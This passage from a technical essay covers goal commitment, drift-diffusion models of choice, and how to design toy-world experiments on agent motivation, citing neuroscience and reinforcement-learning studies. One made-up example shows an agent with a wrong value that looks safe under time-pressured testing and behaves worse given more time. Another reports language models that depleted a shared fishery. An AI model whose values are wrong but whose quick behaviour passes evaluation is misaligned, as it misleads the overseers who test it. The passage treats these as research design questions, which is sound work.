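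If the combination looks good enough, the lower part of the basal ganglia opens the gate and the rat commits. Each of these areas then holds its part of the goal in working memory. As the rat acts, the stored plan favours movements that fit it, and the stored estimates of benefit and cost serve as a benchmark for progress. The cycle ends when the rat gets the food or gives up. Getting the food produces a dopamine burst if the result was better than expected, while giving up produces a dip, and both update the estimates for next time.

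Giving up needs a mechanism of its own, because a reward that fails to arrive looks just like any other moment when nothing happens. The technical document *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model* assigns the decision to the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, and gives a formula that is equivalent to

P(give up) = G / (G + C)

where G is the total weight of the reasons to give up and C the total weight of the reasons to continue. Three factors contribute to them. For utility, the costs so far count towards G and the expected benefit towards C. For timing, G grows once the moment when the reward usually comes seems to have passed. For progress, the speed at which the agent is approaching the goal adds to C and subtracts from G. Each factor also has its own weight.

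As a made-up example, suppose the costs so far are 2, the expected benefit is 1, the usual time of reward has not yet come, and the weights are all 1. An agent that is standing still gives up with a probability of 2/3. If it is approaching the goal at a speed of 0.5, G falls to 1.5 and C rises to 1.5, so the probability is 1/2. If progress has a weight of 3 instead, G is 0.5 and C is 2.5, so the probability drops to 1/6. Visible progress makes the agent less likely to give up, even though the goal is no more worthwhile than before. The weight on utility tends to be large in the model, which would limit this effect.

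The formula could also make an agent quit too early. It includes costs already incurred, which no later decision can recover, and depends on the speed of approach but not the distance left. A rat that has climbed a long slope could therefore give up one step from the food, although only the last step should matter. The technical document, however, also describes a general bias against giving up, because an agent that gives up has to register all its accumulated costs as disappointment.

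### What the arm maze demonstrates

O'Reilly describes an earlier version of the model, in which a simulated rat chose goals in a cross-shaped maze. The maze contained meat, water, sugar and vegetables, some of which could be rotten or bitter. The rat had two needs at a time and had to find the target that best satisfied them. Once it had chosen a target, each step closer produced dopamine.

The newer arm maze, a toy environment documented in *armaze* (2025), is more flexible. Each arm has a cue at its entrance and an outcome at its far end. The experimenter sets the arm's length, the effort of walking down it, and the size and probability of the reward. *choose* (2025) describes the simulated rodent that learns to run the maze. The rodent has drives such as hunger and thirst, and it values food more when it is hungry.

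The group's *Rubicon Choose Results* (2024) reports first results from 25 runs with six arms, three of which were worse than the others in one respect. When the worse arms delivered their reward only 80% of the time, the model learned to choose them less often. Making their rewards smaller or their slopes harder had similar effects, although the difference in effort had to be large. The model also learned to predict the size of the reward and the effort from the cue alone. It still sometimes chose the worse arms, and the notes conclude that it would need a way to compare options directly to choose the better ones more consistently.

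In the experiment with smaller rewards, the model's preference for the better arms weakened with further training, even though it had learned which arms gave more reward. As it learned to predict each reward, the dopamine errors for good and bad arms became more alike, so the preference shrank. This didn't happen when rewards were sometimes missing, because each missing reward triggered separate learning that suppressed the cue. An agent can therefore learn which option is better and still become less inclined to choose it as the rewards become predictable.

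These results are about how the model selects goals, and they are poor evidence about whether it sticks to them as the theory predicts. The experiments changed what the arms offered and recorded which ones the rodent entered, but they didn't make a goal worse, or an alternative better, after the rodent had committed to that goal. A built-in routine also controls some of the runs by turning the rodent until it sees a suitable cue and then moving it straight ahead. An experimenter would have to switch this routine off before treating persistence as learned.

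Much of the model is unfinished. *choose* says that reward is "not discounted properly" and that the model still needs a way to ignore new cues while it pursues a goal. The technical document describes some mechanisms as brittle. When the simulated rodent gives up, two chemical signals that should arrive together are out of step, and it doesn't properly unlearn cues that no longer lead to reward. How the model learns its action plans is the least clear part of the theory, and subgoals and long-term goals are left for future versions. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Simulations* warns that this family of programs is not yet ready for use in classes.

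### Four ways it could go wrong

Overcommitment is the most obvious risk. An engaged agent may ignore a much better option because its value function has narrowed to the current goal. The give-up formula has no term for alternatives, so an agent that followed it exactly might abandon a failing goal but would never leave a mediocre goal for a better one. The technical document suggests that one half of the brain might keep track of the best alternative, but this is still only an idea. The document also describes a subtler form of overcommitment, "mission creep", in which an agent avoids the disappointment of giving up by switching to a more demanding plan for the same goal that it would have rejected at the start.

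Perseveration means continuing to pursue a goal that can no longer be achieved. To the agent, it may look just like perseverance, since in both cases the agent responds to difficulty by trying harder. The difference is whether the goal can still be achieved, which the experimenter can know in a toy environment.

The caution that protects an agent from bad commitments can also stop it from making good ones. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that this reluctance to start is a major symptom of depression, and perhaps its main cause. They argue that even severely depressed people can feel better once they are absorbed in something, but that the difficulty returns when they next have to choose.

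Finally, an agent may drop a long goal for an easy one. In the model, uncertainty counts against a goal, so the agent favours short and predictable ones. It therefore has to pursue a long project as a series of small goals, and after each one it chooses again and may pick something quicker and more pleasant. An agent could persist with each small goal for minutes and still never finish a project that takes a week.

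### The case for stubborn goals

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, 2025) gives three reasons why persistence that looks like a fault may be useful. First, it saves mental effort, because someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne doesn't have to consider every other recipe while shopping. Second, the decision offers some protection against temporary shifts in preference, such as wanting a takeaway when they pass one hungry in the evening. Third, a concrete goal can provide motivation when the real benefit is remote or hard to measure, as when people who play football for their health focus on winning the match.

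Holton and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stay with their choice once they saw the costs, although they had not yet invested anything. This points to something other than the sunk-cost effect, the usual explanation for stubbornness, in which people continue because they have already invested so much. People are also much more flexible about means than about ends. If the shop has run out of lasagne sheets, they may drive to another one before they consider a different dinner.

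In another experiment, participants worked towards a goal while the value of that goal and of its alternatives kept changing. As they progressed, they paid less and less attention to the alternatives but still noticed when their own goal lost value. This is roughly what the give-up formula would predict, though participants did not ignore the alternatives completely. Holton and colleagues call giving up the "glaring challenge" for Rubicon models, since an agent that has stopped deliberating still needs a way to abandon its goal. They suggest that the agent compares its current goal with a stored standard, such as the usual rate of progress, much as foraging animals seem to do when deciding to leave a patch of food. The Rubicon formula is one attempt at a rule for giving up, but nobody has yet shown that it makes an agent give up at the right time.

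All three benefits depend on the agent's circumstances. If thinking takes no time or effort, nothing tempts the agent and the reward is clear, the agent gains nothing by sticking to a goal. An experimenter therefore has to determine whether the toy environment includes these pressures before calling persistence a failure.

### Measuring the failures

The arm maze already logs whether the rodent is searching, deciding, approaching or giving up, and it can let the rodent switch arms midway. The measurements proposed below build on these features. The first two assume the experimenter has fixed how much effort a unit of reward is worth.

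| Failure | What the experimenter does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to start | Offers one arm and gradually raises its reward | How far the reward must exceed the cost of the run before the rodent enters half the time |
| Overcommitment | Improves a second arm, in plain view, once the rodent has entered the first | How much better the second arm must be, after subtracting the cost of switching, before the rodent switches half the time |
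| Perseveration | Leaves the end of an arm empty | How many more times the rodent tries to eat after its first failed attempt |
| Dropping a long goal | Links several arms so that only the last has a large reward, and offers a small one at each junction | How often the rodent takes a small reward and abandons the chain when finishing would pay more |

Perseveration is the easiest to score, because the reward's presence is fixed at the start of each run, so every attempt after the first failure is wasted. The experimenter would still have to check that the rodent had enough experience to learn this. The last measurement needs linked arms, which the maze currently lacks.

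High scores alone wouldn't show that the two value functions caused them. For example, a rodent might stay in its arm because it hadn't noticed that the other arm had improved. It would help to compare it with a second rodent that has the same training but keeps using the cautious selection values after it has committed. If the second rodent switched arms more readily but finished fewer long runs, that would be decent evidence that goal engagement causes both the stubbornness and its benefits.

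## How does the drift-diffusion model turn preferences into choices?

An experimenter who sees only what an agent chooses can easily confuse a careless agent with one that wants the wrong thing. With the drift-diffusion model, the experimenter can often tell them apart, because the model also uses the time each choice takes. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the agent takes the option for that boundary. Psychologists have used the model widely for quick judgements, such as whether a screen shows more white or more black pixels. In a choice between two rewards, the evidence is the agent's fluctuating sense of which one is better.

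### The equation

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, analyse the basic model, which in the notation used here is

dx = v dt + s dW

The balance of evidence between the two options is x, and the agent chooses one option if x reaches +a first and the other if it reaches −a first. In each short interval dt, x moves by v dt plus a random step, s dW. The drift v is the average speed and direction of that movement, so it expresses which option the agent favours and how strongly. The boundary a is the amount of evidence the agent requires before choosing, so a more cautious agent has a higher a. The starting point is the value of x before any evidence comes in, and a value other than 0 biases the choice towards one option. Non-decision time, which covers seeing the options and physically responding,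 adds to the response time but doesn't affect the choice.

Even the movement used to make a choice can give one option a head start. *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* (2021) modelled how people accepted or refused offers that mixed a reward with something unpleasant. The model fitted better when the starting point could depend on whether people had to push or pull a joystick to accept.

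Waiting for more evidence helps because drift adds up steadily while the random steps partly cancel out. With v = 0.5 and s = 1, in one unit of time drift moves x by 0.5 and noise typically moves it by 1. After 16 units, drift has moved it by 8 and noise by about 4.

The formula for accuracy follows from the same idea. Suppose the drift is equally likely to be +v or −v, and the agent has to find out which. When the evidence stands at x, the logarithm of the odds that the drift is positive is 2vx/s². An agent that stops at +a therefore stops when these log odds are 2va/s², and its chance of being right is

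accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

The mean decision time takes one more step. With this accuracy, x ends on average at a × tanh(va/s²), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Since x covers that distance at an average speed of v,

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Both formulas assume that the process starts at 0. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024) treats the boundaries as levels of log odds, which combine the agent's prior belief with the new evidence. A biased start then represents a prior belief that one option is probably better, which is sensible if that option usually has been better.

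### What caution repairs and what it makes worse

In the following made-up example, the upper boundary stands for an action that the designer approves of and the lower boundary for one that the designer doesn't. The noise s is 1. If the start x₀ is not 0, the chance of the approved action is

(1 − exp(−2v(a + x₀))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

The table gives the share of approved choices and the mean decision time for four agents, each with a narrow and a wide boundary.

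| Agent | Drift | Start | Narrow boundary (a = 1) | Wide boundary (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right value, neutral start | 0.5 | 0 | 73%, time 0.92 | 88%, time 3.05 |
| Right value, bad start | 0.5 | −0.5 | 46%, time 0.82 | 79%, time 3.33 |
| Wrong value, neutral start | −0.5 | 0 | 27%, time 0.92 | 12%, time 3.05 |
| Wrong value, good start | −0.5 | 0.5 | 54%, time 0.82 | 21%, time 3.33 |

These numbers are fairly realistic. Srivastava and colleagues note that va/s² is usually around 1 in fits to two-option decisions, as it is for the right-value agents with the wide boundary.

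Caution helps an agent that has the right value but starts out biased toward the wrong action. This agent takes the approved action less than half the time when it decides quickly, but its initial bias matters less as more evidence comes in. Caution makes the choices of an agent with the wrong value worse, because the agent chooses the wrong action more reliably after careful thought. Telling an agent to think longer therefore helps only if its values are right. Even then, the agent with the right value and a neutral start takes more than three times as long to choose the approved action 15 percentage points more often.

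The agent with the wrong value and a good start is the most worrying. When it decides quickly, it takes the approved action more often than the agent with the right value and a bad start. An experimenter who tested both only under time pressure would mistake it for the safer agent, and giving them more time would reverse the ranking.

Decision times can also reveal a biased start, even when time pressure stays the same. From a neutral start, both actions take equally long on average, whatever the drift. With the right value, a bad start and the narrow boundary, approved choices take 1.17 on average and disapproved choices take 0.53. Quick disapproved choices and slow approved ones would suggest that the agent starts out biased towards the wrong action and sometimes overcomes that bias.

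### When the values come from learning

The basic model assumes that preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. Pedersen and Frank (2020), in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, describe a version that learns. After each choice, the reward prediction error updates the value of the chosen option, and the drift on the next trial is

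v = c × (value of the upper option − value of the lower option)

where c is how strongly a difference in value drives the choice. If both options start with the same value, the drift is 0, and the agent chooses at random. As learning separates the values, its choices become faster and more consistent. With c = 1 and learned values of 0.8 and 0.3, the drift is the 0.5 of the example above.

Pedersen and Frank fitted this version to people choosing between pairs of symbols. In the easiest pair, one symbol brought a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, while in the hardest the rates were 60% and 40%. On average, c was about 3.3, the learning rate was 0.09, and the two boundaries were 0.86 apart. By a rough calculation, someone with these averages who had learned the true odds would pick the better symbol about 85% of the time in the easiest pair and 64% in the hardest. This person would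 know which symbol was better in both pairs, so choosing the worse one is weak evidence of a mistaken value.

*A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* (Fontanesi, Gluth and colleagues, 2019) tested a learning version of the drift-diffusion model on 32 people. Each block had four options, worth 36, 40, 50 or 54 points on average. On each trial, people chose between two of them and then saw how many points each had given. They chose faster and more accurately with practice, and also when the two options differed by 14 points on average rather than 4.

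People also decided faster when both options were good, even if the difference between them was no larger. Drift that depends only on the difference can't explain this. Fontanesi and colleagues considered one explanation, that people lower their boundary when they expect a good reward either way. An agent that did the same would be least careful where the rewards were largest. An experimenter who raised all the rewards in a toy environment, expecting nothing to change, could then accidentally make a biased starting point more harmful.

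*A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* (Miletić, Boag and colleagues, 2021) shows that the most common learning version of the drift-diffusion model consistently misses important features of people's response times while they learn. The paper proposes a race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach its threshold is chosen. Most toy environments offer more than two options, which a race model can also handle.

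### How the brain seems to raise the boundary

When two options are almost equally good, it makes sense to slow down. One theory is that the subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the basal ganglia, holds back a response until more evidence has come in. Surgeons sometimes implant stimulating electrodes there to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, so researchers can compare the same person's choices with the stimulation on and off.

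*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) did this using pairs of symbols like those above. Once people have learned the odds, choosing between an 80% symbol and a 70% symbol involves much more conflict than choosing between 80% and 30%. People normally slow down for high-conflict choices, but patients sped up when the stimulation was on. Their dopamine medication didn't affect this, but it impaired their ability to learn from bad outcomes. So stimulation seemed to affect caution, and medication seemed to affect how patients learned values, although both can make a person look impulsive.

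The patients' faster decisions under conflict are better evidence about the boundary than the normal slowing is. Options with similar values produce a low drift, which slows choices even if the boundary doesn't change. A lowered boundary can explain why the patients sped up, but a low drift can't.

Later studies measured the boundary more directly. *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus* (Herz, Zavala and colleagues, 2016) found that slow rhythms in the subthalamic nucleus predicted trial-to-trial changes in the boundary, but the relation depended on how cautious the person was being. The experiment on working memory gates with letters and symbols, described earlier, also found a higher boundary when people had to switch what they stored or used.

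The effect of stimulation is less uniform than the theory suggests. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses to Bursts* (London, Pourfar and Mogilner, 2019) gave eight patients a listening task and ended some trials at unpredictable moments, to compare choices patients made when they were ready with choices they had to make early. A lowered boundary should make the choices people are ready for less accurate, but the study found this only on left-sided trials. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018) examined a different change, in which the boundary falls during a single choice so that the person doesn't deliberate indefinitely. Stimulation did not affect this fall in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward.

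Yang (2024), in *Unraveling the enigmatic role of the subthalamic nucleus*, discusses experiments on monkeys in which neurons there contributed causally to decisions, but separate groups of neurons had different patterns of activity. Raising the boundary under conflict is probably one of several things the nucleus does. A modeller can give a simulated agent this kind of caution by making the boundary, a, depend on how close the two values are, but the brain may not control caution through a single parameter.

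### What rewards and penalties change

A faster or more careful agent may be responding to what it stands to gain or to what it stands to lose. Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, predicted how each should affect the parameters. They assumed that people maximise

(R × accuracy − P × error rate) / (decision time + non-decision time) − E × v²

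where R is how much a person values the reward for a correct answer, P is how much they mind the penalty for an error, and E is the cost of effort. Without the last term, the best drift would be infinite, because concentrating harder would always pay.

The earlier example shows why a larger penalty should raise the boundary. The agent has a drift of 0.5, a neutral start and a non-decision time of 1, and approved choices count as correct. The calculation omits the effort cost, which is the same for both boundaries. If the reward and the penalty are both 1, the agent earns 0.24 per unit of time with the narrow boundary and 0.19 with the wide one, so it should decide quickly. If the penalty rises to 5, it loses 0.32 per unit of time with the narrow boundary but still earns 0.07 with the wide one.

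In the experiment, 32 people did the Stroop task, naming the colour in which a word is printed while ignoring the word's meaning. They worked in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds and could do as many trials as they liked in each. A cue before each interval showed whether a correct answer would earn 1 or 10 cents, and whether an error would cost 1 or 10 cents. Larger rewards made people faster but no less accurate. Larger penalties made them slower and more accurate. In the fitted model, larger rewards raised the drift and, to a lesser extent, lowered the boundary, while larger penalties raised the boundary, as Leng and colleagues had predicted.

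They point out that performance alone doesn't reveal which incentive a person cares about, since someone may answer quickly because they want the reward or because they don't mind the penalty. Drift and boundary together narrow this down, but only if people maximise something like the formula. Yee (2024) argues in *Neural and Computational Mechanisms of Motivation and Decision-making* that it is unclear what people are optimising, and that they may be trying to reach an internal state, such as a better mood or less effort, rather than to earn as much as possible.

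The effect of reward on the boundary also varies between tasks. Yee describes an experiment by Ballard and colleagues in which people learned to associate certain contexts with reward. Reward raised the drift, but it also raised the boundary and lengthened non-decision time. The assumption that reward makes people less cautious is therefore not safe to build into a simulated agent.

Penalties could also backfire in an agent with a wrong value. If a penalty only raises the boundary, the agent will choose the wrong action more often, like the agent with a drift of −0.5 in the example. In the learning version, a penalty also lowers the value of the action it follows, which counteracts this effect. If the boundary rises at once and the value changes slowly, the agent could choose the wrong action more often at first and less often later. Leng and colleagues announced the stakes in advance and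 didn't test this, but it would be easy to try in a toy environment.

### Different causes, same behaviour

Many parameter combinations produce the same choices. The next table, also with made-up numbers, compares three agents with s = 1 that each take the approved action 73% of the time.

| Agent | Drift | Boundary | Start | Mean time, approved choices | Mean time, other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
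| Quick, clear preference | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Careful, weak preference | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| No preference, head start | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

The agent with no preference matters most for a study of motivation because it seems to favour the approved action but doesn't value it more than the alternative. If its head start came from the position of a button, moving the button could remove the head start, and the agent would then choose at random. Giving this agent more time to decide would also weaken its apparent preference, while the agent with the clear preference would become more consistent.

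Many studies of learning record only choices and model them with softmax, a rule that uses a "reward sensitivity" to turn a difference in value into a probability. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) shows that with a neutral start, this sensitivity equals the distance between the boundaries multiplied by c. A person with low sensitivity may therefore care little about rewards or may decide in a hurry. The difference matters in research on depression, which often asks whether patients respond less to reward.

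Lapses of attention can have the same effect. Bian and colleagues analysed a task in which people identified cartoon faces by the length of their mouths and earned rewards more often for one kind of face. In their model, each person switches between an engaged state, in which learned values drive the choice, and a lapsed state, in which the person guesses. Patients with depression were engaged less often than healthy people and took longer to decide when they were engaged. But *Trial-history biases* argues that people can seem to lapse when the results of earlier trials have in fact biased how they accumulate evidence.

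Response times rule out many of these alternatives, but not all. If the drift v, boundary a and noise s all double, neither the choices nor the times change. Researchers therefore fix s, usually at 1. *Semantic influences on object detection* (2025) explains that the drift can then be read as a ratio of signal to noise. Fixing s is misleading only if the noise changes. If a reward made people concentrate and halved their noise, their fitted drift and boundary would both double, even if their actual drift and boundary stayed the same. Something like this might have contributed to the higher drift and boundary in the experiment by Ballard and colleagues.

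A change in gain is just as hard to detect. *Tamping Ramping* (2015) assumes that dopamine multiplies both the drift and the noise. Doubling both has the same effect on choices and response times as halving the boundary. An agent that looks impulsive may therefore have a low boundary or a high gain, and no amount of data on its choices and response times can distinguish the two. An experimenter can look up the gain in a simulated agent but would need some other measurement to find it in a person.

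*Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making Can Be Reduced to a One-Dimensional* (2008) shows that models with quite different neural parts can behave like a single diffusion equation, so the earlier warning about inferring a mechanism from a good fit applies here too.

Better software has made fitting much faster, but these limits remain. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to estimate the parameters of more than 14 billion variants of decision models. It recovered most parameters accurately from simulated data, and its errors fell by 31 to 40% when the number of trials rose from 200 to 1,000. But it couldn't reliably recover how much the drift varies from trial to trial. In a model of how attention affects choice, neither this network nor one trained specifically for that model could identify how much people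 discount the option they aren't looking at. Even accurate recovery wouldn't show whether a person's fitted parameters carry over to a different task.

Even if researchers recovered the parameters perfectly, they couldn't tell from them where a preference came from. The basic model takes the drift as given, and the learning version takes the reward as given and explains only how values follow from it. Suppose an experimenter offered the agents trained on CoinRun a choice between the coin and the right-hand end of the level. The fitted drift could show how strongly they preferred the end, but not that the coin's fixed position in training had caused the preference.

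## How is an experiment on motivation in a toy world built?

To find out where an agent's preference came from, an experimenter has to control what the agent learns from. This takes a series of design choices, and an early mistake can make the later results impossible to interpret. An agent with several bodily needs is a useful running example because it can fail by getting too much of something as well as too little.

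### The agent and its drives

Suppose the agent lives on a small grid and needs food and water. The experimenter first decides how the agent learns, and should pick the simplest kind of agent that could have the suspected fault. A model-free learner is enough for studying habits, but a study of overcommitment needs an agent that can commit to a goal.

The agent's needs come next. A homeostatic drive is a need with a set point, so that too much is as bad as too little. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives, and *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes how later researchers turned this idea into a reward for learning agents. For a single need, a simple version is

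drive = (set point − level)²

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

In the following made-up example, the set point is 10, the agent's food level starts at 7, and each meal adds 2 units. The last column shows a plain reward of 1 per unit eaten.

| Meal | Food level | Drive | Homeostatic reward | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 → 9 | 9 → 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 → 11 | 1 → 1 | 0 | 2 |
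| 3 | 11 → 13 | 1 → 9 | −8 | 2 |

An agent that overeats after training on the plain reward has learned what the designer rewarded, so the fault is in the reward. Overeating after training on the homeostatic reward is more interesting for a study of learned motivation, because the fault is then somewhere in the agent's learning.

The three homeostatic rewards add up to 0 because the agent ends as far above the set point as it began below it. In general, without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. An agent could therefore gorge itself and then fast until its level was back to normal without reducing its total reward. Keramati and Gutkin showed that maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted sum of the drives, so with discounting, time spent away from the set point lowers the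 total.

When the agent has two needs, the designer also has to choose how to combine them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general formula for the drive and leaves its exponents as free parameters. If the drive is the sum of squared distances from the set points, the first meal in the table is worth 8 however thirsty the agent is. If the drive is the straight-line distance, the same meal is worth 2 to an agent with enough water but only about 0.9 to one whose water is 4 below its set point. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the same kind of effect, in which a growing second need shrinks the reward for satisfying the first. An agent that neglects food when it is thirsty may therefore be responding correctly to the designer's formula.

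The agent's architecture could also be responsible. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) explains that an agent can learn one set of values that takes all its needs into account, or it can learn a separate set for each need and use only the set for its strongest current need. The second kind of agent will ignore its thirst until thirst becomes its strongest need.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that an agent's needs should affect its ability to function, and describes a vulnerable agent as one that finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse. This is more realistic, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If thirst slows the agent down and it fails to reach the water, an experimenter can't easily tell whether it was pursuing something else or was too weak.

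A small group in Hamburg started the aintelope project in 2022, which took the idea of innate drives further. The group followed a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes to reverse-engineer human social instincts. It built a toy world with a simple reinforcement-learning agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. It hoped to show that a few instincts can produce complex behaviour, that an agent with them needs less training than one without, and that in groups they can lead to behaviour consistent with altruism or honesty. These were aims rather than findings. The project's code later supported the grid-world benchmarks described below.

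### The world, the goal and the change

The world should contain only what the question requires, because every extra object gives the agent another way to fail. For the running example, a few tiles, one source of food and one of water may be enough.

The experimenter then writes down the intended goal separately from the reward, such as keeping both levels within 2 units of their set points throughout the episode. In a world this small, the experimenter can also write a simple program designed to achieve the goal, for example by visiting whichever source the agent needs more and otherwise staying put. If this program does badly, the task is flawed.

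Language models complicate these experiments further because they may add goals the experimenter did not set. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), language models played a grid game without being asked to save steps or maximise their score. Several seemed to partly infer these goals anyway and traded them off against finishing the task. An experimenter who did not expect this trade-off could mistake it for a fault.

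The experiment also needs a change that makes the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Suppose that during training the food was always in the same corner and the agent was always hungry when it went there. It could have learned to correct its hunger, to eat, or to go to the corner. Two tests are enough to tell these apart:

| Test | Goal is to correct hunger | Goal is to eat | Goal is to reach the corner |
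|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, food moved elsewhere | Goes to the food | Goes to the food | Goes to the corner |
| Full, food moved elsewhere | Leaves the food alone | Goes to the food | Goes to the corner |

It helps to fill in a table like this before running the experiment. If two columns are identical, the planned tests can't distinguish those goals, and repeating the tests won't help.

### Making a reward worthless

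Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal is working for a particular reward. The experimenter makes the reward worthless, as in the rat lever-pressing experiments described earlier, and sees whether the animal still works for it.

With a simulated agent, the procedure could go as follows. The agent first learns that the left lever gives one food and the right lever another, equally nourishing one. Then, with the levers out of reach, the experimenter spoils the first food so that eating it lowers the agent's food level by 2, and lets the agent eat it until it learns this. Next, the experimenter returns both levers, which no longer deliver anything, and counts the presses. Finally, the experimenter offers the spoiled food directly. If the agent refuses the food but still pressed the left lever as often as the right one, it wasn't pressing for the food.

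The numbers from the earlier table show why this works. A model-free learner that always pressed the left lever at a food level of 7 has stored a value of 8 for it. Spoiled food would now lower the food level from 7 to 5 and raise the drive from 9 to 25, giving a reward of −16. The model-free learner hasn't pressed the lever since the food went bad, so its stored value is still 8 and it presses. A model-based learner predicts that the lever will deliver spoiled food and doesn't press it.

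The levers must give no food during the test, because otherwise the model-free learner would learn the left lever's new value by pressing it. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value would fall from 8 to below 0 after four presses that each gave spoiled food, and the two agents would soon behave alike. It is also best to switch learning off during the test, which is easy in a simulation but impossible in a rat.

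Animal experimenters often devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. This is riskier with a simulated agent that can observe its own food level. If the agent was sometimes full during training, even a model-free learner will have stored a low value for pressing when full. It would stop pressing without predicting any outcome, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it plans. Spoiling the food avoids this problem, as long as the agent never encountered spoiled food while learning to press.

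### Can't or won't?

An agent that fails to keep its needs in balance may be pursuing the wrong thing, or it may be unable to do better. Before concluding anything about the agent's motivation, the experimenter has to show that the agent can see what it needs to, reach the food and water, and cope with the length of the task.

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) built a set of grid-world benchmarks. The simplest world, Food Unbounded, is a check on whether an agent can use the environment at all. More food is always better there, so an agent that does badly probably can't. The others add one difficulty after another. Two have dangerous tiles or wandering predators. The homeostasis worlds penalise both too little and too much food. Later ones do the same for water, and the hardest also have gold and silver to collect. In the sustainability world, food regrows more slowly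 when little is left, and in the last world agents have to share. The agents train on one set of random layouts and are tested on another.

The table shows average scores per step for an agent that moves at random, for the best of three versions of a deep Q-network (a neural network that learns a value for each action), and for a program with hand-written rules.

| World | Random | Deep Q-network | Hand-written rules |
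|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.85 | 19.75 | 19.90 |
| Danger Tiles | −1.15 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 19.10 | 18.19 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −169.57 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink, gold and silver | −176.47 | −166.37 | 16.82 |
| Sustainability | 9.04 | 2.08 | 0.64 |

The network finds food almost perfectly and avoids danger, but it does little better than chance when it has to keep food near a set point. A few simple rules can solve this task. Keeping the layout fixed improved the network's score on food homeostasis only slightly, so unfamiliar maps aren't the main obstacle.

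These scores don't establish that the network is greedy, because the total combines the penalties for eating too little and too much. The experimenter would have to look at the two separately, which the benchmark allows. The network may also have failed to learn, since, unlike the CoinRun agents, it did badly even on the kind of task it had trained on.

The random agent scored best on sustainability because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to grow all over the map. The hand-written program scored worst because its rules barely account for regrowth. An agent can therefore look restrained because it is slow, and a program that is a sound reference in one world can be a poor one in another.

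Comparing agents of different ability is another way to separate competence from motivation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) put groups of language models in charge of a shared fishery that had to last 12 months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept it going, while smaller models such as GPT-4o mini usually ruined the stock within a month or two, typically by taking more than 70% of it at the first harvest. When prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did, GPT-4o mini and several other models lasted longer. This suggests that they had failed to foresee the collapse rather than preferred it. Such a hint is most informative when it supplies a fact, because an agent given an instruction may improve just by obeying it.

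### Controls and repeated runs

An ablation removes one part of the agent or the world to see whether the behaviour depends on it. In the running example, the experimenter could remove the agent's sense of its own food level. If the agent overeats as much as before, it probably wasn't using that sense.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* used a grid game with four kinds of difficulty, including a limited view and noisy sensing. The researchers first ran the game with all four switched on, using 50 random episodes for each grid size, and later tested each difficulty with the others off. Testing each difficulty alone isolates its effect but misses faults that appear only in combination, so it also helps to start from the full game and remove one difficulty at a time.

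Random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a simulation, matter because serious failures can be rare. Pihlakas saw deep Q-networks that did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. At that rate, an experimenter who runs 10 trials has a 60% chance of seeing no failure, and needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing one trained agent repeatedly does not replace training several, since another agent with the same design might have learned something else.

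Averaging over runs can hide the failure under study. Suppose the agent in one run collects 10 units of food and no water at each step, and the agent in another run does the opposite. On average they collect 5 of each, which looks balanced. The experimenter should score each run first and then count how many failed.

### What happened when language models had two needs

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models similar tasks as text. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step the model received the current numbers and its latest rewards, and replied with how much to consume. Nobody trained the models on these tasks, so any tendency they showed came from their earlier training or from the conversation.

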